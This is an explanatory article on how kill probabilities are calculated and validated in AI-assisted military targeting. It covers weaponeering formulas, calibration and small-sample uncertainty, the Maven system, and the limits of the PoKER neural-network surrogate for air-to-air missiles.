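# Kill-probability estimates in AI-assisted military targeting: how they are made and how far they can be trusted

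## What a kill probability states and where planners meet one

A kill probability is the estimated chance that an attack will damage its target to a stated degree under stated conditions. Armed forces use these estimates to decide which weapon to use against a target, and how many. The calculations are much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI), but military planning staffs have begun to use them alongside AI software that finds possible targets and proposes ways to strike them.

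Suppose a planner sees "90%" beside a proposed strike on a mobile missile launcher. The number may be the chance that a bomb that reaches the launcher will wreck it. It may be the chance that the whole mission succeeds, from take-off to the launcher's destruction. Or it may be the probability an image-recognition model assigns to the vehicle being a launcher. These events have different probabilities, so a planner who confuses them can make a serious mistake even when the figure is correct.

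### The event and its conditions

Damage varies in degree, but weapons analysts usually reduce it to two outcomes, killed or not killed. *Damage Prediction*, a set of teaching notes on the Federation of American Scientists' website, counts a target as killed once it is out of action and defines the probability of kill (Pk) as the likelihood of that event. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) acknowledges that ruling out partial damage is often unrealistic, but keeps the assumption because practically all analysis uses it.

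The kill criterion separates the two outcomes by setting the degree of damage or loss of function that counts as a kill. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide*, an older manual for targeting staff, lists mobility kills, firepower kills, catastrophic kills and several more, some of which specify a time period. For a parked aircraft, "prevent take-off" damage has a 4-hour and a 24-hour version, while a catastrophic kill leaves only scrap and spare parts. An aircraft beyond repair also cannot take off, so a given bomb must be at least as likely to prevent a given aircraft from taking off as to destroy it. A bomb with a 90% probability of keeping an aircraft on the ground for four hours may have a far lower probability of destroying it. *Damage Criterion*, a Marine Corps planning table, therefore gives every probability with its criterion, such as 0.7 to 0.9 for a firepower kill on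 field artillery, 0.7 to 0.8 for a collapsed bridge span, and 0.1 for harassment of personnel.

A kill probability depends on the conditions of the attack as much as on the criterion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on joint targeting, lists inputs including the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's release altitude, range and angle of fall. It describes the estimates as specific to one pairing of force and target, and cautions against assuming that they hold in other circumstances, since even minor variations can change them. Headquarters staff also work from nominal performance data, which may differ from what the unit flying the mission knows about its own weapons.

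For a group of targets, the percentage is instead the average fraction destroyed. The Air Force guide compares a parking area with 10 aircraft, where the available force would achieve 0.70, with one that holds 30, where it would achieve 0.40. The first attack would destroy seven aircraft on average and the second twelve, so a planner who wants to destroy the most aircraft should choose the second, other things being equal, despite its lower percentage.

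### The chain behind a successful strike

A strike does what the commander wants only if a series of conditions all hold. US practice handles these conditions in different places and includes only some of them in the kill probability.

| What must be true | Where US practice deals with it |
|---|---|
| The target is what the planner believes it to be | Positive identification, a check before the attack |
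| It is still there | Tracking, and a fresh check of location during execution |
| The weapon arrives | Probability of arrival (Pa) |
| The weapon functions | Inside the probability of damage (Pd), for non-nuclear weapons |
| The damage meets the kill criterion | Probability of damage (Pd) |

The figure that comes out of weaponeering (working out which weapon, and how many, should produce a required level of damage) is normally Pd. According to the Air Force guide, Pd is the chance of meeting the damage criterion on the assumption that the weapon arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the same from the other side: the estimates do not address whether the delivery system will survive to reach the target. Analysts work out arrival separately, from enemy defences, weather and maintenance failures, and the guide then multiplies the two into what it calls damage expectancy:

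DE = Pd × Pa

With a Pd of 0.90 and a Pa of 0.80, damage expectancy is their product, 0.72. Joint doctrine also allows staff to include the arrival estimate in Pd, so planners have to ask whether a figure labeled Pd already accounts for arrival.

Identity and presence appear in neither factor. Doctrine handles them as procedures: staff identify the target, keep a sensor on it, and go back to locating it if they lose track. Such checks end in a yes or a no, and once the answer is yes, any remaining doubt drops out of the calculation. To see how much can drop out, take invented values of 0.90 for the chance that the object really is a launcher and 0.85 for the chance that it has not driven off. If each factor is the probability of its link given that the earlier links hold, the chance of the whole chain is

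0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

and the "90%" on the screen, correct as a weapon-effects figure, belongs to a strike with little better than an even chance of doing its job.

Sending more weapons only partly solves this problem. If two aircraft attack and each gets through or fails independently of the other, the chance that at least one delivers the required damage is 1 − 0.28², or about 0.92. (The U.S. Air Force guide warns against combining the two Pd values first and then applying Pa, which gives 0.79 because it treats the aircraft as arriving or failing together.) But both aircraft attack the same spot based on the same identification. If the vehicle is a decoy or has left, neither succeeds. With the values above, the probability of success for the whole chain therefore cannot exceed 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, however many aircraft attack.

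Researchers are still working out how to state a probability for the complete chain. In *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains*, Adams, Kyer and colleagues (2025) treat each step, from finding the target to assessing the result, as an event that either succeeds or fails, and calculate the chance that the whole chain succeeds. They proposed their models because they knew of no general mathematical formulation for military kill chains.

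### Percentages that look alike

Three kinds of percentage circulate in discussions of AI-assisted targeting, and readers often treat them as one.

The figure described so far is the weapon-effect figure. Its reference class is a long run of deliveries of the same weapon, released in the same way against the same kind of target. It is conditional on the target having been identified correctly.

Recognition confidence is the number a model attaches to its own output, such as 0.9 for "this is a launcher". It concerns only the object in the picture, not any weapon. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability, so testing is needed to establish whether objects scored at 0.9 are launchers nine times in ten. The difference between identifying a target correctly and hitting it effectively matters even when no AI is involved. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts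 the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade among the mistakes of military decision-making. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, but it was the wrong building. A high weapon-effect figure would have been accurate, but it would have meant more damage to the embassy.

The share of plans judged workable comes from trials of planning software. Testers give a tool a set of problems, the tool writes courses of action (plans that match forces and weapons to targets in time and place), and reviewers decide which of them a staff could carry out. A result of 90% means that reviewers judged 90% of the plans workable on paper. A plan can be workable because the aircraft and fuel are available, even if its weapon has a poor chance of destroying a hardened target.

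The first two can go into one calculation if testing has shown that the recognition score behaves like a probability. The third doesn't belong in the chain for a particular strike, because it describes a tool's output over a batch of problems, not the launcher.

### Calibration, and why one strike settles little

The same check applies whichever event a percentage refers to. A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten of the events given 90% happen. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities more extreme than the frequencies justify, too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. The figures below are invented and show two forecasters who each rate 400 strikes.

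| Stated kill probability | Strikes | Kills, calibrated forecaster | Kills, overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 61 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 71 |

The overconfident forecaster still ranks the strikes in the right order, which is enough for a commander who only wants to know which option is best. But it misleads a commander who needs to know whether one bomb is enough, because the strikes it rates at 90% succeed only about 71% of the time. A forecaster can also be calibrated and still give no help in choosing between strikes. If 70% of all strikes succeed, one that gives every strike a 70% chance is an example.

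Each row of such a table must draw on more than one strike. A forecast of 90% allows for one failure in ten, so a single failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A single success doesn't show that it was right, since a strike with a 60% chance of success would usually succeed too. One strike can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even ten strikes are weak evidence, because with a true kill probability of 90%, seven or fewer kills still occur about 7% of the time. A hundred strikes are much stronger evidence, because at the same probability the chance of 71 or fewer kills is less than one in a million.

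Weaponeering yields an average over many repetitions and, in the words of the Air Force guide, "does not predict the outcome of every munition delivery." *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI tools, using the example of a fair coin. Enough tosses will make an observer nearly certain that the chance of heads is 50%, but the next toss will be as uncertain as before. The paper concludes that commanders must still exercise judgement, however good the data.

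Long runs of comparable strikes are rare in war. According to the guide, combat yields very little of the information needed to predict weapon effectiveness, so analysts rely on controlled test firings and extrapolate the rest. The kill count also depends on battle damage assessment (the judgement, after a strike, of what was hit and how badly), so errors in that assessment carry over into the count.

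### Decision-support systems and Maven

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers targets, forecasts or plans to a person who makes the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the AI-enabled kind by six functions. It takes in and organises many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its stored knowledge with other users, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems. An officer in charge of artillery might receive a list of likely threats, with a priority for each and suggestions for which units could best engage them.

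US doctrine divides attacking a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Image recognition helps mainly with finding, while a kill probability belongs to the "target" step, when staff do the weaponeering and choose among options. Planned air strikes follow a slower, standard 72-hour cycle, in which weaponeering and aircraft allocation together take up the period from 48 to 18 hours before the day of execution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the targeting team to offer several weapon solutions for each target, ranked by effectiveness, so planners could receive a ranked list of options long before any of the software used AI.

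The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to bring AI to military users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a map-based interface that combines drone video, satellite images, signals intelligence and other feeds. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can query the data in ordinary language through large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, whose remarks also appear in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said that staff now use one system, instead of the previous eight or nine, to identify a target, develop a course of action and carry out the strike.

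Evidence of the system's value mostly concerns speed and staffing. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. According to CSIS, it also helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. These figures don't measure how often the strikes had the effects planners expected.

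Public demonstrations give a fair idea of what a Maven user sees. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it and compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, while an algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates. CSIS mentions no kill probability in the public demonstrations it describes. One may exist on classified networks, and since Maven can take in third-party software, it could in principle display a figure calculated elsewhere.

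Kill probabilities are firmly documented in a different, more traditional set of tools. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the Pentagon test office's report for the 2025 fiscal year, states that the JMEM Weaponeering System "provides warfighters with probability of kill data". The system combines weapon characteristics, delivery accuracy and target vulnerability. It is becoming part of a larger application in which staff also determine a target's coordinates and use a separate tool to estimate collateral damage. The family of tools has more than 18,000 user accounts and supported over 500 strike packages that year.

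Published accounts of AI that forecasts success mostly describe proposals. Probasco and colleagues list success probabilities for courses of action among the uses that government and industry have suggested, only some of which were already available. They advise extra scrutiny for predictions that do not rest on well-understood physical laws. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe analysts looking at a ranked target list with confidence levels and collateral damage estimates, but only as an illustrative use case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are enthusiastic about AI in air planning, but in weaponeering they would use it only to gather information on available weapons, aircraft and crews in one place, and would leave the planning judgement to people.

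## How weapon-effects models calculate the figure

Weaponeers calculate a probability of damage from data on what it takes to disable the target, how widely the weapon's impacts scatter, and how quickly the chance of a kill falls with distance from the impact. The result is an average over all the places the weapon might land. In the simplest case, a one-line calculation is enough to show where a figure such as 0.90 comes from.

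### The manuals and their software

American weaponeers take their data and methods from the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals (JMEMs). The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, chartered in December 1968, maintains the manuals. The armed services had been publishing their own data on air-dropped weapons, and the group was chartered to reconcile the gaps and inaccuracies, according to *A Solution to the Weaponeering Puzzle*, a briefing on its work (Thompson, 2002). The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, now describes the manuals as the Pentagon's only source of effectiveness data and methods for non-nuclear weapons.

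The manuals have since become software. The JMEM Weaponeering System uses their data to estimate the aimpoint, delivery conditions and number of weapons needed for a desired effect. In the 2025 fiscal year, the group fielded a first version of the system inside its larger targeting application, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. New plug-ins will model buildings in cross-section, followed by bridges, bunkers and runways. Some allied forces receive stand-alone tables in which their planners look up precalculated kill probabilities.

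Adding a target to the manuals used to take about two years by Thompson's estimate, from collecting intelligence to producing a probability. At the time, military commands had identified about 660 targets.

### From damaged parts to a killed target

Analysts first build a geometric model of the target, such as a vehicle or building, and identify its critical components. For aircraft, the National Academies describe a critical component as one whose loss would deprive the aircraft of an essential function. The functions that keep an aircraft flying are lift, thrust and control. The list of critical components depends on the kill criterion, so it would be different if the criterion were preventing take-off for four hours.

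Analysts then combine the component probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 0.3 chance of cutting each of two hydraulic lines, independently of the other. If the aircraft needs both lines, the chance of a kill is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If either line is enough, the chance is 0.3², or 0.09. The 0.09 figure is too low if the lines run side by side and one burst can cut both. Designers therefore put redundant hydraulic components on opposite sides of the aircraft.

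Vulnerability models differ in how closely they simulate damage. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory describes two models for armoured vehicles. The compartment model takes kill probabilities from curves fitted to past damage. The point-burst model represents the spray of debris that flies into the vehicle when a projectile perforates the armour.

### The damage function and the average

A damage function summarises this work as a curve. Washburn defines D(r) as the probability that a weapon kills the target when it lands a distance r away. The crudest version is the "cookie cutter", which gives a certain kill inside a fixed radius and no chance of one outside it. A smoother choice is the Gaussian damage function:

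D(r) = exp(−r²/2b²)

The width b sets how fast the curve falls. If b is 15 m, a value made up for illustration, the chance of a kill is 1 for a direct hit, about 0.61 for a miss of 15 m and about 0.14 for a miss of 30 m.

The other input is delivery error, the scatter of impacts around the aimpoint. In the textbook case, the aimpoint is exactly on the target and the scatter is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation s in every direction. Washburn justifies the Gaussian shape by the central limit theorem, since a firing error is usually the sum of several roughly independent errors. With s = 5 m, half of all rounds land within 5.9 m of the target, a radius weaponeers call the circular error probable.

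Under these assumptions the miss distance has the probability density

f(r) = (r/s²) exp(−r²/2s²)

To get the kill probability, multiply the chance of each miss distance by the chance of a kill at that distance, and add up the products over all distances:

P = ∫ D(r) f(r) dr = (1/s²) ∫ r exp[−(r²/2)(1/b² + 1/s²)] dr

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Since the integral of r exp(−cr²/2) over that range is 1/c, the result is

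P = (1/s²) / (1/b² + 1/s²) = b²/(b² + s²)

With b = 15 m and s = 5 m, P is 225/250, or 0.90. Splitting the same calculation into four rings around the target shows what contributes to this figure.

| Distance from target | Share of rounds | Average chance of a kill | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 39.3% | 0.97 | 0.384 |
| 5–10 m | 47.1% | 0.89 | 0.419 |
| 10–15 m | 12.4% | 0.74 | 0.091 |
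| Over 15 m | 1.1% | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| All distances | 100% | | 0.900 |

More than half of the failures come from rounds that land between 5 and 10 m away while the weapon is performing to specification.

The formula's result depends only on the ratio of b to s. A ratio of 3 gives a kill probability of 0.90, while 0.99 requires a ratio of about 10. The formula assumes that every round functions. If 5% are duds, the 0.90 drops to 0.855. The result matches the true chance of a kill only if b, s and the target's position are right. If any of these inputs is old or false, the true chance can be much lower.

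### How much the shape of the curve matters

The choice of damage function can change the result as much as the data do. Analysts often summarise a weapon by its lethal area, which is the damage function added up over the whole ground plane. For the Gaussian curve this is 2πb², or about 1,414 m² in the example. A cookie cutter with the same lethal area has a radius of 21.2 m, and with the same 5 m scatter it gives a kill probability of 0.9999. Washburn describes a family of curves between these two, all with the same lethal area, and one of moderate steepness gives 0.98. An analyst who knew the lethal area and the scatter exactly could therefore put the chance of failure at one in ten with the Gaussian curve or one in 8,000 with the cookie cutter. The choice has some physical basis, since Washburn notes that fragmentation weapons generally have a more gradual curve than weapons that kill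 by blast pressure.

*Optimization of Aimpoints for Coordinate-Seeking Weapons* (Lee, 2015), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared three damage functions by simulating salvos against a single target. The first was a rectangular cookie cutter. The second was the Carleton function, a smooth curve whose width can differ along and across the line of flight. The third and most detailed was a grid with a separate damage probability for each cell around the impact. When Lee optimised the aimpoints for each function, the grid gave the lowest probability, as it did for single weapons. The grid also took the longest to run, and the thesis leaves users to balance accuracy against run time.

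Simple curves can also understate a weapon's effects. *Precision-guided Munitions Effects Representation* (Moten, 2017), a US Army analysis memo, reports that the Carleton function underestimates damage close to the burst but is excellent farther out. The Army's analysts therefore combined it with a cookie-cutter function.

The textbook case also assumes that impacts scatter equally in all directions around the target, which they rarely do. If they spread farther along the line of flight than across it, or centre on a point beside the target, the cookie-cutter calculation has no simple formula and needs numerical methods. According to Washburn, people have used the simple formula anyway in cases where it is "at best approximate".

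### Several rounds at one target

The earlier calculation for two aircraft extends to any number of rounds. If each of n rounds independently kills with probability p, the chance that at least one kills is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two rounds at 0.90 give 0.99, and three give 0.999.

Allocation software can use this rule. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out models for dividing weapons among targets. When an attacker must be almost certain of hitting a target, the models cap the chance that every assigned weapon misses at a small limit, ε. Taking logarithms turns the product of miss probabilities into a sum, which makes the constraint linear and easier to optimise. With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.001, three rounds meet the limit.

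They meet it only if the rounds are independent. Washburn separates dispersion, which varies from round to round, from bias, which shifts a whole salvo in the same direction. A misaligned sight or an error in the target's location can produce a tight group of impacts in the wrong place. In an extreme case, the entire 5 m scatter would be bias, so all rounds in a salvo would land on the same spot, but each would still have an independent chance of a kill at that distance. The chance that all n rounds fail would then be n! × 9!/(n + 9)!, which gives the right-hand column below.

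| Rounds | Kill probability, independent scatter | Kill probability, fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.9990 | 0.9955 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9986 |

The differences look small, but with four rounds the shared error makes failure about 14 times as likely. Meeting the 0.001 limit on the probability of failure takes five rounds instead of three. Moten gives a similar result for the Carleton function: with a shared aiming error, the target's chance of survival falls more slowly than the independent rule predicts. Tests that fire one round per salvo cannot reveal the problem, because the table's two columns are the same for one round.

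### Where the inputs come from

Washburn's notes treat the damage function as known, but in practice analysts have to estimate it from live firings, component tests, engineering models and expert judgement.

The coordinating group oversees the Joint Live Fire programme, which supplies much of the physical evidence. According to DOT&E, the programme ran more than 60 experiments in fiscal year 2025 on the debris behind perforated armour, using optical equipment to track the fragments. It also tested how fragments penetrate bundles of wiring. The results help analysts decide how much damage puts a component out of action, and the kill probability of the whole target depends on many such small decisions.

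Test results often reach the planner indirectly. According to DOT&E's report for 2022, engineers use test data on debris, craters and blast to improve and validate detailed simulations, and the fast-running models inside the planning software are built on those simulations. Each simplification can introduce error. In the Army work that Moten documents, analysts fitted a regression formula to calculated kill probabilities so that a larger combat model could use them. An adjustment raised R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, from 0.66 to 0.79. The formula still poorly predicted high kill probabilities, which the analysts cared about most, because low values dominated the data. They eventually built separate models for different types of munition.

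Experts, when available, fill some of the remaining gaps. Welling and Aguirre (2024), of the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, write in *Smart Munitions Effectiveness Model* that expert guidance on detailed inputs is often missing or late. Analysts must then set a lower and an upper bound for each input and run the model across the range, which can take too long to be practical. They say the Army usually evaluates smart munitions with a mix of dated, low-fidelity simulations validated against "limited physical testing".

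The case for the new model rests partly on its agreement with a simulation from the early 1990s. Because the older model had passed formal validation and accreditation, the agreement is some evidence for the new one. It is stronger evidence that the new code works than that its predictions are true, since two models that share a mistaken assumption can agree and both be wrong.

For some targets there was little to validate. The 2022 report called the tools and data for attacking ships, submarines and small boats "either insufficient or non-existent". By 2025 the group had added several maritime targets to a handbook and released its first damage cards for ships, but tests to close the remaining gaps continued. Two decades earlier, in the group's briefing, Thompson had warned of data shortfalls for critical pairings of weapon and target and said the manuals' "credibility is that of the models".

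### What small samples leave open

Small samples are as weak a guide on a test range as in combat. Nine kills in 10 firings and 900 in 1,000 both give an estimate of 0.90, but they support it very differently. A confidence interval expresses the difference. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for counts of successes, is

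[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of kills, n the number of firings and z = 1.96. The last column of the table carries the uncertainty through the rule for two independent rounds.

| Kills in test | Estimate | 95% interval, one round | Resulting range, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.84–0.9997 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.986–0.993 |

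When an estimate from the small test gives a planner a kill probability of 0.99 for two rounds, the true probability may be 0.84. Even a perfect score leaves doubt, since 10 kills in 10 firings give an interval of 0.72 to 1.00. Raising the lower end to 0.90 takes 35 kills without a failure.

Analysts can learn more from a few firings by measuring where each round lands. Suppose 10 impacts around a known aimpoint give an estimated s of 5 m. If the scatter is circular and Gaussian, the 95% interval for s is about 3.8 to 7.2 m. With b fixed at 15 m, the kill probability then lies between 0.81 and 0.94, a narrower range than 0.60 to 0.98. But this range assumes that the damage function is correct, and changing only the curve moved the kill probability from 0.90 to 0.9999.

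Comparing a model with test firings raises the same difficulty. In 1986 the US Army fired live ammunition at Bradley fighting vehicles loaded for combat. The Army's leadership, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and Congress disagreed about the role of such firings and how to interpret the results, and their dispute led to the National Research Council's *Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology for Combat Vehicle Vulnerability*. Part of the problem is that the compartment model predicts an average, whereas a firing produces one particular pattern of damage. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory warned that comparing the two shot by shot "can be a meaningless exercise". The model also lacked the spatial detail to compare damage component by component. To address both shortcomings, the laboratory extended the point-burst method to predict which components a shot may damage and how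 often, so that testers could check more than whether the vehicle was lost.

### Checking predictions after use

Combat could supply the large samples that test ranges cannot. The coordinating group collects strike records partly to check its weaponeering tools. According to DOT&E, the group gathered data on tens of thousands of strikes in the 2022 fiscal year. By 2025 it was feeding mission reports, weaponeering data and full-motion video from two US commands into a searchable database, and its developers were working on ways to extract strike information from operational chat logs. DOT&E calls this information "perishable", since details may be lost if nobody saves them soon after a strike.

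The 2025 report describes this collection at length but doesn't state how often strikes achieved their predicted effects. To work that out, analysts would need the prediction made before each strike, the kill criterion behind it, a reliable damage assessment and the number of weapons each target received. The number of weapons matters because firing several at one target makes errors in the single-round figure harder to see. If a weapon kills 80% of the time instead of the predicted 90%, firing two at each target will still destroy 96% of targets, against a predicted 99%, assuming the two results are independent.

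## How machine learning predicts kill probability from simulated engagements

A short formula can give a bomb's kill probability against a stationary target. But an aircraft can turn away from a missile, so analysts have to simulate both flights to find out how close the missile will come. Some researchers now train machine-learning models on the results of many such simulations so that a pilot can get an estimate almost instantly.

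PoKER, a recent Brazilian model for air-to-air missiles, uses a neural network to estimate kill probabilities. Its estimates differ from those calculated from a simulator by an average of 2.33 percentage points. Its developers have not shown how close the simulator-based probabilities are to the results of real firings.

### Why researchers replace the simulation

A surrogate model is a fast substitute for a slower one. Pruett and Hester (2016), in *The Creation of Surrogate Models for Fast Estimation of Complex Model Outcomes*, describe it as a black box that reproduces a more complex model's output. They built surrogates for simulations of human physiology, and they note that the method saves time "at the cost of rigor and generality".

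A fighter's cockpit display shows a weapon engagement zone, the region in which a missile has a good chance of reaching a given target. A computer can find this zone by simulating missile flights during the engagement, but more commonly it uses a simple surrogate, interpolating between earlier simulation results stored in a table. A neural network can replace the table. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, trained one on 50,000 simulated launches, but the network estimated only the maximum launch range, not the chance of a kill.

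A kill probability takes more computing, because one simulated launch gives only one outcome, and a program has to average outcomes over many ways the target might react. The 10 million simulations behind PoKER, a later project by the same group, took about 40 days on one machine, or about a third of a second each. At that rate, averaging over 1,000 reactions for a single launch position would take almost six minutes, far too long for a pilot deciding whether to fire.

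Crews may also lack the original software. Torres-Carrasquillo, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Regressionally-Estimated, CDE-Optimized, Integrated Into Launch (RECOIL) Weaponeering*, built learned models for the AC-130J gunship because weaponeering software is not available during dynamic targeting, which makes up most of the aircraft's operations. There is more time on the ground, where US forces use an established tool, the Joint Anti-Air Model, every day to plan and debrief air combat, according to DOT&E.

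### How PoKER works

*PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire radar-guided missiles at aircraft tens of kilometres away. The name stands for Probability of Kill Estimation Rate. A conventional display marks limits such as the missile's maximum range and the no-escape zone, inside which the target has little chance of outflying the missile. PoKER also estimates how the chance of a kill changes between those limits.

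The group varied 11 inputs, including the altitude of both aircraft (1,000 to 45,000 feet), the distance between them (5 to 45 nautical miles) and the target's evasive turn. Military fighter pilots helped set the ranges. The group chose input values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice, so 10 million runs include 10 million different values of every input. A regular grid would have covered the ranges poorly, since four values of each input already make more than 4 million combinations and five make nearly 49 million.

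Each run produced a miss distance, the closest the missile came to the target. The group converted this distance into a kill probability with a lethality model, which serves the same purpose as the damage function in weaponeering. They then trained models to predict that probability from the launch conditions and the target's reaction.

Before training, the group removed improbable launches by hand. It also dropped the target's acceleration from the inputs because it correlated strongly with the size of the turn. A fifth of the remaining data served as a test set. The group compared three types of model on the same task:

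- Polynomial regression fits a curve made of powers and products of the inputs, here up to the fourth degree.
- XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
- The neural network had three hidden layers of 128 units, which the group chose from 50 configurations.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 11.52 points | 17.21 points | 67.9% |
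| XGBoost | 5.04 points | 10.82 points | 87.3% |
| Neural network | 2.33 points | 7.20 points | 94.4% |

The network processed the test set in 6.65 seconds, slightly faster than the other two models. It was significantly more accurate than polynomial regression, but its advantage over XGBoost was not significant. The XGBoost result is weak evidence against the network. The reported test statistic implies that the three models ranked in the same order in all five rounds of cross-validation, but a rank-based test cannot detect a one-place difference from only five rounds.

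### Small typical errors and occasional large ones

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The two are equal if every error is the same size. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. For PoKER's network it is about 3.1 times as large, so a small share of the predictions must have errors far larger than the average.

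The two figures do not reveal how many predictions are bad, or how bad. The error patterns below are invented.

| Pattern of errors | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction off by 2.3 points | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bell curve | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 89.5% exact, 10.5% off by 22.2 points | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| 96.3% off by 1 point, 3.7% off by 37 points | 2.3 | 7.2 |

Either of the last two patterns would fit the network's results. In the last one, about one prediction in 27 is so far off that a displayed kill probability of 90% could correspond to a simulated one of 53%.

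Large errors are most likely where a slight change in the launch turns a hit into a miss, because a smooth function fits a sudden drop poorly. The missing acceleration input may add to these errors. Two launches can have the same values for the other ten inputs and still end differently because one target turned harder, but the network must give both the same prediction.

The network's R² of 94.4% means that its mean squared error was 5.6% of what it would have been if it had predicted the average kill probability for every launch. The published figures also imply that the simulated kill probabilities had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so the network had a lot of variation to explain.

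These figures average the size of the error over all the test launches and ignore its direction, so they don't show how large the error is for predictions of 90% or more, or whether those predictions tend to be too high. A pilot who fires only when the display shows at least 90% needs to know both.

### Accuracy against the simulator and against the world

The test set came from the same simulator as the training data, so the error figures measure how closely the network matches the simulator. Suppose the simulator gives a launch a 90% chance of a kill, the network predicts 88%, and real launches of that kind succeed 60% of the time. The test would record an error of two percentage points, even though the prediction is 28 points too high. With 10 million simulated runs, sampling error is no longer the main concern, as it was with ten test firings. More runs can reduce the error measured by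 the test, but they can't correct the gap between the simulator and real launches because every run shares the simulator's assumptions.

The target's behaviour is the hardest of these to get right. A pilot about to fire cannot know how soon the target will react or how far it will turn, so PoKER draws both values from probability distributions. The group assumed that the target would always turn away from the launcher as far as possible, with a standard deviation of 5% of the expected turn, or 9 degrees for a 180-degree turn. Reaction times fall into three bands between 15 and 30 seconds, depending on the target's orientation, with a spread of about 5%, or roughly one second, within each band.

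Experts proposed these values, and an independent group of experts then judged whether the turns and delays in simulated scenarios matched their own experience. This procedure, called face validation, can catch absurd values, but it cannot establish how often real pilots react within 15 seconds or turn the wrong way.

Dantas and colleagues call their assumptions conservative because a target that evades as well as it can should be harder to hit than an average one. The turn they assume supports that claim, but the delay they assume may undermine it. They acknowledge that a radar warning receiver could alert the target at once and prompt a quick response, yet they sampled no reaction times shorter than 15 seconds. A target that turns away sooner will usually be harder to hit at long range. As an invented example, if the kill probability were 90% against slow reactions and 40% against fast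 ones, and 30% of pilots reacted fast, the overall figure would be 75%. A model trained only on simulations of slow reactions would then be 15 points too high, even if it reproduced its simulator perfectly.

PoKER still allows for more variation than some earlier work. In one Bayesian-network model that the group reviewed, the target always turned as soon as it detected the missile. A Bayesian network represents a situation as linked variables, with a probability for each variable given the ones that influence it. Experts often supply these probabilities. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes testing them with sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each value over a plausible range and record how much the output changes. The same method could show how much PoKER's estimates depend on the assumed reaction time.

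The conversion from miss distance to kill probability adds another simplification. The simulated targets flew at 300 to 700 knots on headings all round the compass, but the lethality calculation used one missile speed, one target speed and one angle between their paths for every launch. Two missiles that pass their targets at the same distance therefore get the same kill probability, even if one overtakes its target from behind and the other meets it head-on. This problem cannot be detected from the network's test score, because the test's reference answers came from the same conversion.

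The group also narrowed the test by removing improbable launches. One discarded case was an aircraft at 1,000 feet firing at a target at 45,000 feet, which the group considered extremely rare because a pilot would most likely climb first. Removing them is sensible if the model only has to work in ordinary conditions. But a pilot under surprise attack may have no time to climb, and the test results don't show how accurate the network would be in that case.

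None of PoKER's 11 sampled inputs represents position and velocity errors, delays or lost updates in the target data that a missile receives over a datalink. A modern air-to-air missile relies on these data until its own radar locks on. *Effects of datalink target data on air-to-air missile performance* (Öström, Sailaranta and Virtanen, 2023) lists all of these problems among the factors that determine the quality of the data.

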